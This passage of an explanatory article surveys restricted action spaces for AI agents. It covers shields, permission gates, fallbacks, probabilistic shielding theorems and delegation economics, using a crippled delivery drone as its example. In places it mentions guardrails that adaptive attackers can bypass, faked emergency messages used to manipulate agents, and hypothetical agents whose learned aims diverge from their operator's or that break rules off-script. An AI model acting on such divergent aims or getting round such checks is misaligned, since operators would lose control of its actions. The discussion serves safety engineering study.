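# Restricted action spaces in safety-critical AI: predictable behaviour and recovery in unforeseen emergencies

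## What it means to restrict an AI system's actions

An AI system that controls something, such as an aircraft or a company's database, has an *action space*, the set of actions it can take in a given situation. A *restricted action space* is what remains after designers remove or block some of the physically possible actions. Designers do this to make systems safer and easier to predict. For example, they may prohibit a warehouse robot from leaving its aisle or a coding assistant from deleting files without asking. In an emergency that nobody planned for, however, the blocked action may be the one that would have prevented the harm. Roboticists, security engineers and the companies that train language models disagree about how much weight to give that risk.

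Suppose a delivery drone has four motors, and its software lets it land only on marked pads, which the operator has surveyed and keeps clear. The drone loses a motor over a suburb, two kilometres from the nearest pad and directly above an empty sports field.

The pads resemble a requirement that US regulators have proposed for routine drone flights beyond the operator's line of sight. Under the proposed rule, known as Part 108, every flight would start from a designated, access-controlled site with approved launch and landing zones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The rule was still pending in November 2026, Aviation Week reported in *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

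### States, actions and policies

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards through trial and error. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, which for the drone includes its position, height and speed, and perhaps the wind and battery level. An *action* is anything the agent can do next, and a *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. An *unsafe state* is one the designers have marked as a violation, such as one where the drone's position overlaps a wall.

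The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls a state *dangerous* if the environment can force the agent into an unsafe state whatever the agent does. Its example is also a package-delivery drone. In one cell of the map, beside a building, the drone has not yet hit anything, but the wind may carry it into the wall whichever of its two available moves it makes.

The controller of a healthy four-motor drone sets four quantities independently: total thrust and three turning forces. *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure* (Al Lawati and Akhtar, 2026) uses the standard result that a dead rotor ties one turning force to the other inputs, leaving three independent quantities. The drone can no longer control its heading, but it can still control its altitude and position. In simulation, the paper's controller kept a three-rotor drone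 on its path. So the drone can physically land on the sports field, and only its software prevents it.

Whether this counts as an *unforeseen emergency* depends on what the designers modelled. Drone designers know that motors fail, but if they assumed that a drone in flight can always reach a pad and left motor health out of the state description, the software represents a drone over the field with three working motors as being in the same state as one with four. It therefore blocks the same actions in both cases.

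### Ways of taking an action away

The bluntest method is to remove the action. The drone's software then has no command for landing at arbitrary coordinates, and nobody can restore one mid-flight without new software. *Masking*, which is more selective, keeps the command, but before each choice a filter hides it unless the drone is above a pad, so the agent chooses from the remaining actions.

Designers can also let the agent choose freely and then correct its choice. For example, the drone proposes to descend onto the field, a checker rejects this, and a different action goes to the motors. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys the ways to pick the substitute: a random action from the approved set, the approved action closest to the original, or the output of a failsafe controller. For the drone, the closest approved action to a descent might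 be a hover just above the grass, which drains the battery without solving the problem. When time is short and the situation is complex, computing the whole approved set may take too long, which leaves the failsafe controller as the only feasible option, according to the paper. A simple, trusted controller that takes over in this way is a *backup policy*. A component that checks actions against a model of the environment, and blocks or replaces those that fail, is a *shield*.

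A careful checker refuses too much by design. Krasowski and colleagues write $A$ for all actions, $A_s(s)$ for those that really are safe in state $s$, and $A_\varphi(s)$ for those that the checker can prove safe. The sets nest:

$$A_\varphi(s) \subseteq A_s(s) \subseteq A.$$

The shield refuses any safe action that the checker cannot prove safe. Such a refusal is a *false block*, and refusing the landing on the field is a serious one. *Permissiveness* is the amount of safe behaviour that a restriction allows, so a perfectly permissive shield would have $A_\varphi(s) = A_s(s)$.

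With software agents, restriction more often means withholding a tool. A language-model agent acts by calling external functions, such as a database query or a payment, and it can call only the functions that someone has connected. If a language model planned the drone's route, the operator might give it a tool for choosing among landing pads but none for landing elsewhere. This follows the principle of *least privilege*, which is to give an agent only the access its task needs. Many tools are available to withhold. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

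A *permission gate* leaves the tool connected, but a person or an automated checker must approve its use. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a typical gate for agents that run on a user's own computer. The gate intercepts each proposed action, applies written rules, and allows the action, denies it or asks the user. With a permission gate, the drone would ask a remote operator for permission to land on the field.

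Last, designers can fix a *fallback*, a response decided in advance for when the system cannot continue normally. Amazon's delivery drones have one called a "safe contingent landing". On 18 November 2025, in Waco, Texas, a drone leaving a customer's yard caught one of its six propellers in a cable, its motors shut down and it came down under control with no injuries, according to Air Freight News' *FAA probes Amazon after delivery drone snaps internet cable in Texas*. FOX Business, in *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*, described the landing as a feature for unexpected situations, whereas Amazon, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable*, said it ends a mission early "when specific conditions warrant it". The difference matters because, although the cable strike was unexpected, engineers had already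 decided how the aircraft should respond to such an event. Coming straight down was suitable in a Waco yard but could kill someone if the drone were over a motorway.

The consequences of blocking an action also depend on the system. Krasowski and colleagues point out that doing nothing usually counts as an action too. When a gate blocks a software agent's payment, the money stays where it was, and someone can usually sort the matter out later. But a damaged drone that is forbidden to land stays in the air while its battery runs down.

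### Limits in code and limits in words

All of these methods restrict the agent from outside its decision-making. A designer can instead put "land only on marked pads" in a language model's instructions, or train the model to behave that way, but compliance then depends on the model.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) shows the difference between instructing a model and checking its actions in code. In its airline-booking test, some customers press for things the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. A check in ordinary code rejects every tool call that breaks a rule written into it, however persuasive the customer, while an instruction works only as long as the model follows it. Surapani and colleagues base their whole design on this difference. They do not treat the planning model as a trusted decision-maker, and they require something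 outside it to check each tool call as it is made.

Even thorough training, like a written instruction, does not guarantee that a model will comply. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and the preface acknowledges that the models' behaviour may not always match the text. Checks outside the agent can also fail. Some guardrails are language models that read the agent's output and look for violations, and *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a study of permission systems, notes that attackers who adapt to such guardrails can get past them. Fixed rules in code avoid that weakness, but whoever writes them must specify them exactly.

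A drone whose pad rule is written in code cannot break it, even in an emergency. If the rule is only an instruction, the drone might break it in an emergency and land on the field. Such an *off-script action*, one outside the permitted set, the instructions or the written procedure, could save the aircraft. But the drone might also break the rule when nothing is wrong, because it mistook a shadow for a fault or because someone sent it a false emergency message.

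### The dispute

Tight restriction makes a system easier to test. An operator can inspect forty landing pads for wires, slopes and obstructions, but not every lawn in a city. Restriction also helps other people plan, because residents know where drones come down and rescuers know where to look. Askell and Carlsmith list further advantages of clear rules, including that violations are easier to spot, that nobody has to trust the rule-follower's good sense, and that manipulation is harder. Resistance to manipulation matters especially here because a claim of emergency is what an attacker would fake.

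There is also reason to distrust the agent's judgement in an emergency, when flexibility looks most attractive. Krasowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that learning agents perform poorly in states unlike those they trained on, and an emergency that the designers did not foresee is probably also missing from the training data. On this view, designers should accept the rare disaster that a rule causes because improvisation would cause many smaller ones. An exception for emergencies would leave the decision to the system when its judgement is least reliable.

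One argument against restricting a system to a list of actions written in advance is that the list cannot contain the answer to an emergency its designers did not imagine. Adding an entry after each accident only covers accidents like those that have already happened. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for robots that work in the open world, calling hard-coded landing zones and human rescue impractical because there are so many possible failures. A flat roof is a sensible place for a drone to land unless the building is on fire. Neither a person nor a ladder alone is a hazard on a walking robot's route, but a person on a ladder is. No designer can list all such combinations. The paper's alternative uses models that interpret images and text to find landing spots on the roofs in view and rule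 out the dangerous ones.

Their system also relies on lists, though. Engineers or a language model write down general strategies ("empty flat roofs") and general kinds of danger ("near human", "high temperature") beforehand, on the reasoning that endless particular hazards fall under a limited number of broad types. The robot then works out on the spot how those phrases apply to the scene in front of it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how general the advance list should be. Lawyers know this as the choice between rules, such as "no faster than 50", and standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* places Anthropic's constitution for Claude nearer to broad standards.

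Few people hold either position without exceptions. Askell and Carlsmith generally favour judgement, but keep a short list of things Claude must never do. They think firm rules make most sense where errors are very costly, where individual judgement may not be sound enough, or where flexibility would invite manipulation. They also concede that rules fail in situations nobody anticipated. Both points apply to the crippled drone, because a mistake could kill someone and nobody anticipated the situation. General advice about rules and judgement cannot settle such a case, so the answer has to come from evidence about particular systems.

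### Three questions about one crash

Suppose the drone obeys its software, heads for the distant pad and falls on a house. Critics will conflate three separate matters by saying that the restriction caused the crash.

The ban on landing was the wrong restriction over an empty field, but over a crowded street it might have been the best thing about the software. A rule can also be right for ten thousand flights overall and wrong for this one, so a single crash does not show that the operator should have written a different rule.

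Giving an agent another option helps little if the agent would use it badly. To land safely on the field, the drone must notice the fault, fly with its remaining thrust and pick a suitable patch of ground. Al Lawati and Akhtar assume a reliable fault detector and an instant switch to three-rotor control. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing under Single-Motor Loss of Effectiveness* (2026) studies motors that lose only part of their power, and reports that the best way to share out the remaining thrust depends on which motor is failing. Its control software is also told which motor is failing, rather than having to detect it. Ganai and colleagues found that the image-reading models they used to pick landing spots sometimes proposed places near people or cars.

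In an emergency, there may be too little time for anyone to lift a restriction. The proposed US rule would cap flights at 400 feet, and an object falling freely from that height, ignoring air resistance, reaches the ground in about five seconds. A drone flying on three motors has longer, but perhaps not much longer if its controller performs badly. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, observes that requiring human approval makes agents less responsive. Even an automated query to an image-reading model can take several seconds. Ganai and colleagues avoid this delay by having their drone look for landing spots during normal flight and store the coordinates.

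Each failure needs a different fix. If the rule was wrong, it should be rewritten. If the drone would have chosen badly, permitting more actions makes things worse until the drone improves. If the operator would have approved the action but the request arrived too late, the list of permitted actions and the drone may both be fine, and the fault lies in the communication channel between the drone and the operator.

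### Where the evidence comes from

No single kind of evidence settles all three. Mathematical proofs about shields are exact, but they hold only for the designer's model of the world, and an unforeseen emergency is by definition outside that model. Economists' models of delegation, in which one party limits another's choices, depend on assumptions about the agent's goals and information that are hard to verify in a real machine.

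Experiments on learning controllers measure actual behaviour, but mostly on small problems. Krasowski and colleagues, for example, used a pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. The experimenters also choose the emergency, so it is never unforeseen to them. Tests of language-model agents usually treat the written policy as correct. If a benchmark counts every departure from an airline's rules as a violation, it cannot show when a departure would have done some good.

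Records from permission systems in everyday use show which actions people approved or refused, but seldom what a refused action would have done. Aviation has the longest record, including decades with *flight-envelope protection*, software that stops pilots from taking an aircraft past set limits of angle, speed or load. However, that record covers trained humans, and investigators study crashes far more closely than crashes that were averted. Where rules let people depart from procedure in an emergency, most accounts come from people who did so, and reviewers already know the outcome when they judge what those people did.

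Incident reports are the closest evidence to the drone's case and the easiest to misread. On 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone in Huntington Woods, Michigan, struck a fibre-optic cable while climbing away from a delivery, lost a propeller and came down on the roof of a garage or shed, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*, an entry in a public register of robot incidents. CBS News, in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods home*, cited the local power company as saying the drone tangled in an electric line and hit the roof of a home. Investigators tend to resolve such discrepancies as they finish their work. A more lasting problem is that the register entry lists the date, place, drone model and four press sources, but not how many flights the same model completed without trouble. Waco and Huntington Woods make two cable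 strikes in about a year, but nobody can calculate a rate without the number of flights. Incident reports also omit the bad landings that a restriction prevented.

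## What formal guarantees for shields do and do not cover

Designers can guarantee that a shield keeps an agent out of the states they marked as bad, but only within their model of the environment. How much this guarantee helps in an emergency depends on how they derive the blocked actions from that model.

### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the construction with a hot-water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows out at between 0 and 1 litre per second, and flows in at between 1 and 2 litres per second while the inlet valve is open. To limit wear, the controller must keep the valve in each new position for at least three seconds. The flow rates are the model of the environment, and the level limits and the three-second rule are the safety specification.

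The shield-building algorithm treats the problem as a game in which the controller chooses a valve position and the environment then chooses any flow rates that the model permits. The algorithm starts by marking the bad states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment can force the controller into a marked one. When it finds no more to mark, the unmarked states form the *winning region*, and the shield allows an action only if every outcome in the model stays inside that region. For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres, enough to fill the tank from 94. The shield therefore intervenes while the tank still has room.

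This game ignores how likely each outcome is. If the designers have probabilities, they can calculate the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state from each state $s$, written $V_{\min}(s)$. It equals 1 in a bad state, and elsewhere it is the smallest solution of

$$V_{\min}(s) = \min_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\, V_{\min}(s'),$$

where $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. For each action, the formula averages the risk over the states that might come next, and then it takes the lowest average. A model of this kind, made of states, actions and probabilities, is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, call an action safe if it preserves $V_{\min}$, so that the agent can still do as well after taking it as before.

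Suppose that for the drone that has lost a motor above a sports field, landing on the field carries a 5% chance of hurting someone, flying on to the distant pad 30%, and hovering until the battery dies 60%. Then $V_{\min}$ is 0.05 and landing on the field is the only safe action. An action is "safe" in this sense if no available action is safer, so it may still be quite dangerous.

### Shielding before or after the choice

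A shield can mask actions before the agent chooses or correct the choice afterwards. Masking leaves the final decision to the agent but needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Correction works with almost any agent, including one that has finished training, and Alshiekh and colleagues note that the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a shield corrects an unsafe action in the basic construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, it substitutes an arbitrary allowed action, which could be a poor choice in an emergency. They suggest that the agent instead rank several actions and the shield take the first allowed one. An agent trained behind such a shield may also keep proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always corrected them, so operators have to leave the shield on after training.

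The difference between shields that check a choice and shields that list the allowed choices hardly matters for the theory. Heck and colleagues convert the first type into the second by listing every choice that the checking shield would leave unchanged.

### Safety and permissiveness

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shields have two properties, correctness and minimum interference. Heck and colleagues restate them for a limit $\nu$ on the probability of reaching a bad state. *Strong safety* means that any policy stays within the limit once shielded. *Strong permissiveness* means that the shield never alters a policy that was already within the limit.

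A shield can have both if the limit is zero. It can then check each action separately, because any chance of leaving the winning region exceeds that limit, whatever the agent does elsewhere.

The proof holds only if the system starts inside the winning region and the shield has correct information about the current state. For example, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that no shield can ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. The model must also include everything the real environment can do, although it may include more.

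That last allowance affects permissiveness. Alshiekh and colleagues show that each blocked action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model and with everything observed so far, but that may not be the real environment. If the real tank's outflow never drops below half a litre per second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, yet a shield that blocks it still counts as minimally interfering. If the drone's model marks all unsurveyed ground as bad, a shield that rules out the sports field is as permissive as the theorem requires. The theorem therefore sets no limit on false blocks in the real world. It also doesn't show that more freedom would improve the outcome, since an imperfect agent can sometimes do better with fewer options.

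### When every action carries some risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to a bad state with even a tiny probability, so it may block most actions, as Heck and colleagues observe. A risk limit of zero suits a water tank, but a drone with a dead motor has no risk-free action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* states that a shield is formally impossible to compute if no safe action exists, and that the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement if possible. The article mentions sensors and actuators, which rarely fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model that leaves out these failures is too optimistic, while one that assumes constant failure leaves the agent nothing useful to do.

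Lowering the requirement means accepting some probability of a safety violation, usually over a fixed number of steps such as the expected battery life. The time limit is necessary because an event with a small fixed chance at every step becomes practically certain if the system runs long enough.

Even a looser limit may be impossible to meet. With the invented figures, the drone can do no better than 5%, so no policy meets a limit of 1%. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) exclude this case from their proofs by assuming that every state offers an action within the limit. Otherwise, they write, "no shield exists". When no action is within the limit, their software allows the action closest to it and any others that are nearly as good. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use much the same rule in *Adaptive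 Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

Choosing the least bad action would correctly land the drone on the field, but the original limit no longer holds. The rule also works only with the commands in the software. If the manufacturer removed the command for landing at arbitrary coordinates, the least bad remaining action is flying to the pad at 30%.

A filter that substitutes the approved action closest to the agent's own lacks even this rule. *FAITH* (2026) points out that when no action is permitted, the calculation "does not define a least-harm action", so engineers have to specify a separate response. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out a sequence of responses. The robot first tries to brake. If that fails, it backs up to the last state that offered a permitted action, then searches again with more candidate plans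 and a shorter horizon, and finally asks a person to take over. The sequence depends heavily on its first step, a braking manoeuvre that engineers have verified for every state in the robot's operating range. An aircraft with a failing motor has no comparable manoeuvre, and an unforeseen emergency may well fall outside the verified range.

### The impossibility theorem

For limits above zero that the agent can meet, early shields did not provide even the first of the two guarantees.

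*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced the *δ-shield*, which compares each action with the safest one in the same state and allows those that are close enough in safety. However, small risks accumulate. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a model in which an agent can take a slightly risky action B once, but not repeatedly, and stay within a risk limit of 0.1. A shield that allows B whenever the agent could still stay within the limit by choosing the safest actions afterwards will allow B at every step, and an agent that always takes B will exceed the limit.

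Keeping track of past risk solves that problem. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a risk budget to the state, which gives strict safety guarantees for models whose safety-relevant probabilities are known. However, Heck and colleagues prove with a very small example that memory alone cannot provide both guarantees.

The environment moves the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can take a cautious action, which avoids the bad state, or a risky one, which always leads to it. The permitted risk is 0.5.

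| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Probability of the bad state | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Cautious | 0 | Yes |
| Risky | Cautious | 0.5 | Yes |
| Cautious | Risky | 0.5 | Yes |
| Risky | Risky | 1 | No |

Suppose the agent arrives on the left and proposes the risky action. If the shield blocks it, the shield also interferes with an agent that proposes the risky action only on the left, even though that agent's policy is within the limit. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the risky action on the right, because otherwise an agent that proposes it on both sides would take it with probability 1. But that block interferes with an agent that proposes the risky action only on the right, whose policy is also within the limit. So every shield that enforces the limit here changes some policy that already met it.

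The cause is missing information. The total risk depends on what the agent would do on both sides, but in any one run it visits only one. Heck and colleagues extend the proof to every limit strictly between 0 and 1 by putting a random step before the same example. They tune this step so that the combined example stays within the new limit if and only if the original stays within 0.5.

Left and right could stand for two emergencies, such as a failed front motor and a failed rear motor. The operator's risk limit may allow a dangerous manoeuvre in one of them but not in both. A shield dealing with the front motor has no record of what the drone would do about the rear one, so better engineering cannot remove every unnecessary block. The theorem proves only that such environments exist, not how often real ones resemble them. It also applies only to shields that work from the choices an agent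 has made so far. Someone who could inspect the whole policy in advance could distinguish the last row of the table from the other three.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Since no shield can keep both guarantees, Heck and colleagues offer several that keep one and weaken the other.

The *optimistic shield* calculates risk as if the agent would take the safest action on every branch it did not visit. It keeps a running total, the *incurred risk*:

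$$\sum_{k} \Pr(h_k)\,\bigl[\,Q_{\min}(s_k, d_k) - V_{\min}(s_k)\,\bigr].$$

Here $Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)$ is the lowest achievable risk once the agent has made choice $d_k$ in state $s_k$. The bracket is the amount by which that choice raised the risk, and $\Pr(h_k)$ weights it by the probability of getting that far. The shield intervenes when the total would exceed the slack, $\nu - V_{\min}(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. In the two-branch example the slack is 0.5. A risky action on the left adds ½ × 1 = 0.5, which does not exceed the slack, so the shield allows it. The same calculation applies on the right. The shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, but it also allows the policy that is risky on both sides, which has twice the permitted risk. The shield therefore guarantees only that, along any single path, the permitted choices match those of some safe policy.

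The *pessimistic shield* assumes the agent would take the most dangerous action on every branch it did not visit. An agent must make enough cautious choices before the shield will permit a risky one. In the example, the assumed worst case on the other side already uses up the whole 0.5, so the shield blocks the risky action on both sides. It always respects the limit, but it also alters many policies that would have respected it anyway. In the experiments by Heck and colleagues, it permitted the same actions as a classical shield.

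The optimistic and pessimistic shields can also disagree over modest risks. In another example from the paper, the risk limit is 0.2 and the run ends with an unavoidable 10% risk. At the first step, the agent would toss a fair coin to choose between a harmless action and one that adds a separate 10% risk. The optimistic shield computes an incurred risk of 0.045 against a slack of 0.1 and allows the toss. The pessimistic shield requires 0.071 of accumulated safety but computes only 0.0405, so it blocks the toss. If the agent tosses the coin and then takes no further avoidable risks, its total risk is 14.5%, within the 20% limit.

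A *saturated shield* stays within the limit, and no other policy could be added to its allowed set without breaching that limit. In the two-branch example, it could permit the risky action on the left and never on the right, or the reverse. It could also permit the action with probability up to $p$ on one side and $1-p$ on the other. Each of these shields still excludes some safe policies, and the designers' choice of shield determines which ones. For the drone, the designers must decide in advance which motor failure justifies the risky action.

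Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly, so they approach one step by step. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of the agent's past choices and permit each one that keeps the total risk within the limit. The order matters because a useless permission added early can use up risk allowance that a valuable one needs later.

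The paper also describes a shield that learns while the agent is running. It blocks a new risky choice the first time the agent proposes it and can allow it only from the next episode, which is too late for a drone that meets an emergency only once. Updating the shield mid-episode would let acceptable choices through immediately, but the paper proves that this can admit unsafe policies.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove that, under certain technical conditions, their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This is consistent with the theorem because their agent supplies the missing information. Before each step, it declares how it will divide its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. In the two-branch example, it could assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5, and the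 shield would then enforce that division. The drawback is that the agent has to plan its risks in advance across a list of possible next states, and an emergency missing from that list has no share of the budget.

### When the model is wrong

Heck and colleagues assume full knowledge of the MDP. The drone's model leaves out motor health, so its risk estimates apply only when all four motors work. Suppose those estimates are 0.1% for flying to the pad and 5% for landing on the field. A shield using them sends the drone to the pad. Both guarantees may hold inside the model while the real risk of the flight is 30%. The shield also offers no protection against entering a state that the model wrongly treats as harmless.

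Alshiekh and colleagues deal with such departures explicitly. If the environment does something that the model rules out, their game moves to a "paradise state", where the controller has won whatever happens next. They chose this because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model. They prove that a violation can occur only after the model has turned out to be incorrect. Since every action in a paradise state counts as winning, the shield no longer blocks anything there. The drone could land on the field again, but it could also take any unsafe action available to it. This happens only if the shield's inputs reveal the departure. As long as the crippled drone moves in ways that the model permits, the shield keeps restricting it as before.

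In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), a monitor detects when the environment no longer matches the model. The agent then stops pursuing efficiency and tries to steer back to states that the model covers.

Setting the sensitivity of such a monitor is difficult. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) reports an attempt to use the method on a simulated car. The simulation differed so much from the formal model that a strict monitor would have switched off the shield in most of the state space. The researchers relaxed the monitor to check only whether the car was still within the set of states covered by the proof. This kept the shield on, but the monitor then ignored many of the mismatches that the strict version was meant to catch.

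### Shields for a range of models

Robust shields address one kind of model error, wrong probabilities. Their designers replace each probability with an interval. In an example from Brorholt and colleagues, an action leads to a critical state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the application tolerates 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, whereas an optimistic reading would use the lower figure and allow it.

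The intervals usually come from data. Galesloot and colleagues use a standard bound: after $N$ trials of an action in a given state, the margin around an estimated probability is

$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside it. For a single transition and $\delta = 0.05$, 100 trials give a margin of about 14 percentage points and 10,000 trials about 1.4. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues then treat the environment as an adversary that can choose any probabilities within the intervals, and they prove that the shielded agent stays within its risk limit whatever the adversary chooses. The guarantee carries over to the real system if the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, which in their experiments held with 95% confidence. Shields that used single best estimates often broke the limit when data were limited.

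Robustness requires a lot of data. With too few samples, the intervals are so wide that no shield can meet the limit. Data are also scarcest in emergencies, so a robust shield tends to be most restrictive there. Brorholt and colleagues add that an overcautious shield can prevent the exploration that would narrow the intervals. For example, a drone that is barred from landing on grass cannot collect the data that might justify lifting the ban.

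The main gap in these guarantees is outcomes that the designers' assumptions rule out, and more data would not remove it. Galesloot and colleagues, like Brorholt and colleagues, assume that the designers know every transition that can occur and lack only the probabilities. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can do without that knowledge, but then they need a minimum probability for any transition that exists, because no number of samples can prove that an outcome never happens. If the designers set this minimum at one in a thousand and a motor fails on one flight step in a million, the assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. A robust shield can therefore cover a motor failure that the designers listed but whose probability they misjudged, as long as the true probability is within the interval they allowed, but it gives no assurance about a failure they left out.

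### Auditing the assumptions

Defenders of formal methods can reply that every safety measure depends on assumptions, and that a formal guarantee at least states them explicitly. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) requires this. A guarantee must refer to a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the system against both. The world model need not be complete, but it should cover all future effects that matter to the specification and err on the side of caution where feasible. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists four conditions under which an accepted proof makes a deployed system safe. The first is that the verifier accepts only genuine proofs, which someone also has to establish because the verifier is a program.

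The reply is somewhat persuasive in the drone's case. An inspector could read the list of state variables before the first flight, find nothing about motors, and ask what the software does when one fails. After a crash, investigators could identify which assumption was false. Neither is easy with a neural network whose assumptions nobody wrote down.

Inspection is less convincing as a way to prevent accidents. Inspectors find the gaps they think to look for, and they may not think of an emergency that the designers failed to imagine, although someone with a background in aircraft maintenance might well ask about motors. Nor can anyone read every state in a large model. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle billions of states, so an inspector would have to work from the shorter description that generates them. Tests can expose errors that reading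 misses, as happened with the simulated car, whose behaviour differed from its formal model across most of the state space.

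## When fewer options give better results: the theory of delegation

An operator can learn from a proof about a shield which actions the shield will block, but not whether blocking them improves results. Economists and decision theorists study that question by comparing how an agent acts when it has many options and when it has few.

### Why a perfect chooser never gains from a ban

Suppose a drone always picks the action with the best expected result, given everything it knows. Write $A$ for all its actions, $B$ for the smaller set that remains after a ban, and $U(a)$ for the expected value of action $a$. Then

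$$\max_{a \in B} U(a) \le \max_{a \in A} U(a).$$

With the full set of actions, the drone can still pick whatever it would have picked from the smaller set. The ban therefore gains nothing, and it does harm if it removes an action better than all those that remain. The inequality compares expected results, so the action with the best expected result may still turn out badly on a particular day, and a ban on it would then look wise in hindsight.

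A restriction can improve results only if some assumption behind the inequality is false. The drone may make mistakes, such as taking a pond for a lawn. Its aims may differ from its operator's, perhaps because engineers rewarded it for saving battery and it learned to land at the first opportunity. Someone may manipulate it with a false emergency message. Or other people may act on what they expect the drone to do. A helicopter pilot can fly low over a park more safely if drones never land there, and an extortionist has little reason to threaten a payment agent that cannot pay out more than £100. Bans like these can help even if the agent's judgement is perfect, because they change what other people do.

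A result from cybernetics, the study of control systems, favours having more options. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), W. Ross Ashby set out the *law of requisite variety*, under which a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose a drone has four responses to twelve kinds of fault, and any given response leads to a different outcome for each fault. Each response can then produce the desired outcome for only one fault, so the drone can handle at most four of the twelve, however well it chooses its responses.

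Ashby's law sets a minimum number of responses, but having enough of them doesn't guarantee that an agent will choose well. The minimum falls if one response deals with many faults. Landing a drone at once, for example, is a reasonable response to a dead motor, a failing battery or a cracked arm, if the ground below is clear. Designers who cut the list of actions therefore lose less if they keep the ones that work for many faults.

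### The delegation problem

The economist Bengt Holmström combined these considerations in a model he introduced in his 1977 doctoral thesis. A *principal* needs a decision but lacks the information to make it. An *agent* has the information but wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent for good decisions, so it can control the agent only by choosing a set of permitted actions, from which the agent picks its favourite. A larger set lets the agent use more of its knowledge but also gives the agent's own preferences more influence.

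Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, found that the best permitted set is an interval, with no gaps, when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, explain why gaps usually hurt. An agent that wants an action inside the gap has to move to one edge or the other. Some agents move down, which may suit the principal, but others move up and overshoot by even more than they would without the gap. Under common assumptions about how often each situation arises, the harm from the extra overshoot outweighs any benefit from the downward moves. If the agent always wants more than the principal does, the best interval allows every action up to a cap.

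*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies the same kind of model to AI agents. The bias becomes the AI's misalignment, and the permitted set becomes the permissions a developer grants when deploying the system.

### A worked example

Suppose the drone must decide how far to detour from its planned route to avoid wind, cranes and other hazards. On a scale where 1 is the largest detour that ordinary conditions require, the right detour $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Unlike the operator, the drone can see the hazards, but its training penalised near misses so heavily that it always aims for a detour 0.2 longer than the right one. The operator's loss is the square of the error, so large errors matter much more than small ones.

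With full freedom the drone always goes 0.2 too far out, so the loss is $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the operator allows only one detour, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is $1/12$, or about 0.083. Even a biased drone does better than a fixed rule here because it has information the operator lacks. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) makes the same point about AI in general, that handing over particular types of problem can be rational despite moderate misalignment if the AI's better knowledge or wider reach brings enough benefit.

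A cap improves on both. A cap at $c$ affects only the cases in which the drone wants to go beyond it, where $\theta$ is above $c - 0.2$. The best cap equals the average right detour in those cases, a condition that Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state in general form. Here it gives

$$c = \frac{(c - 0.2) + 1}{2}, \qquad \text{so } c = 0.8.$$

When $\theta$ is below 0.6, the drone overshoots by 0.2 as before. When $\theta$ is above 0.6, it flies a detour of exactly 0.8, which is sometimes too much and sometimes too little. The expected loss is

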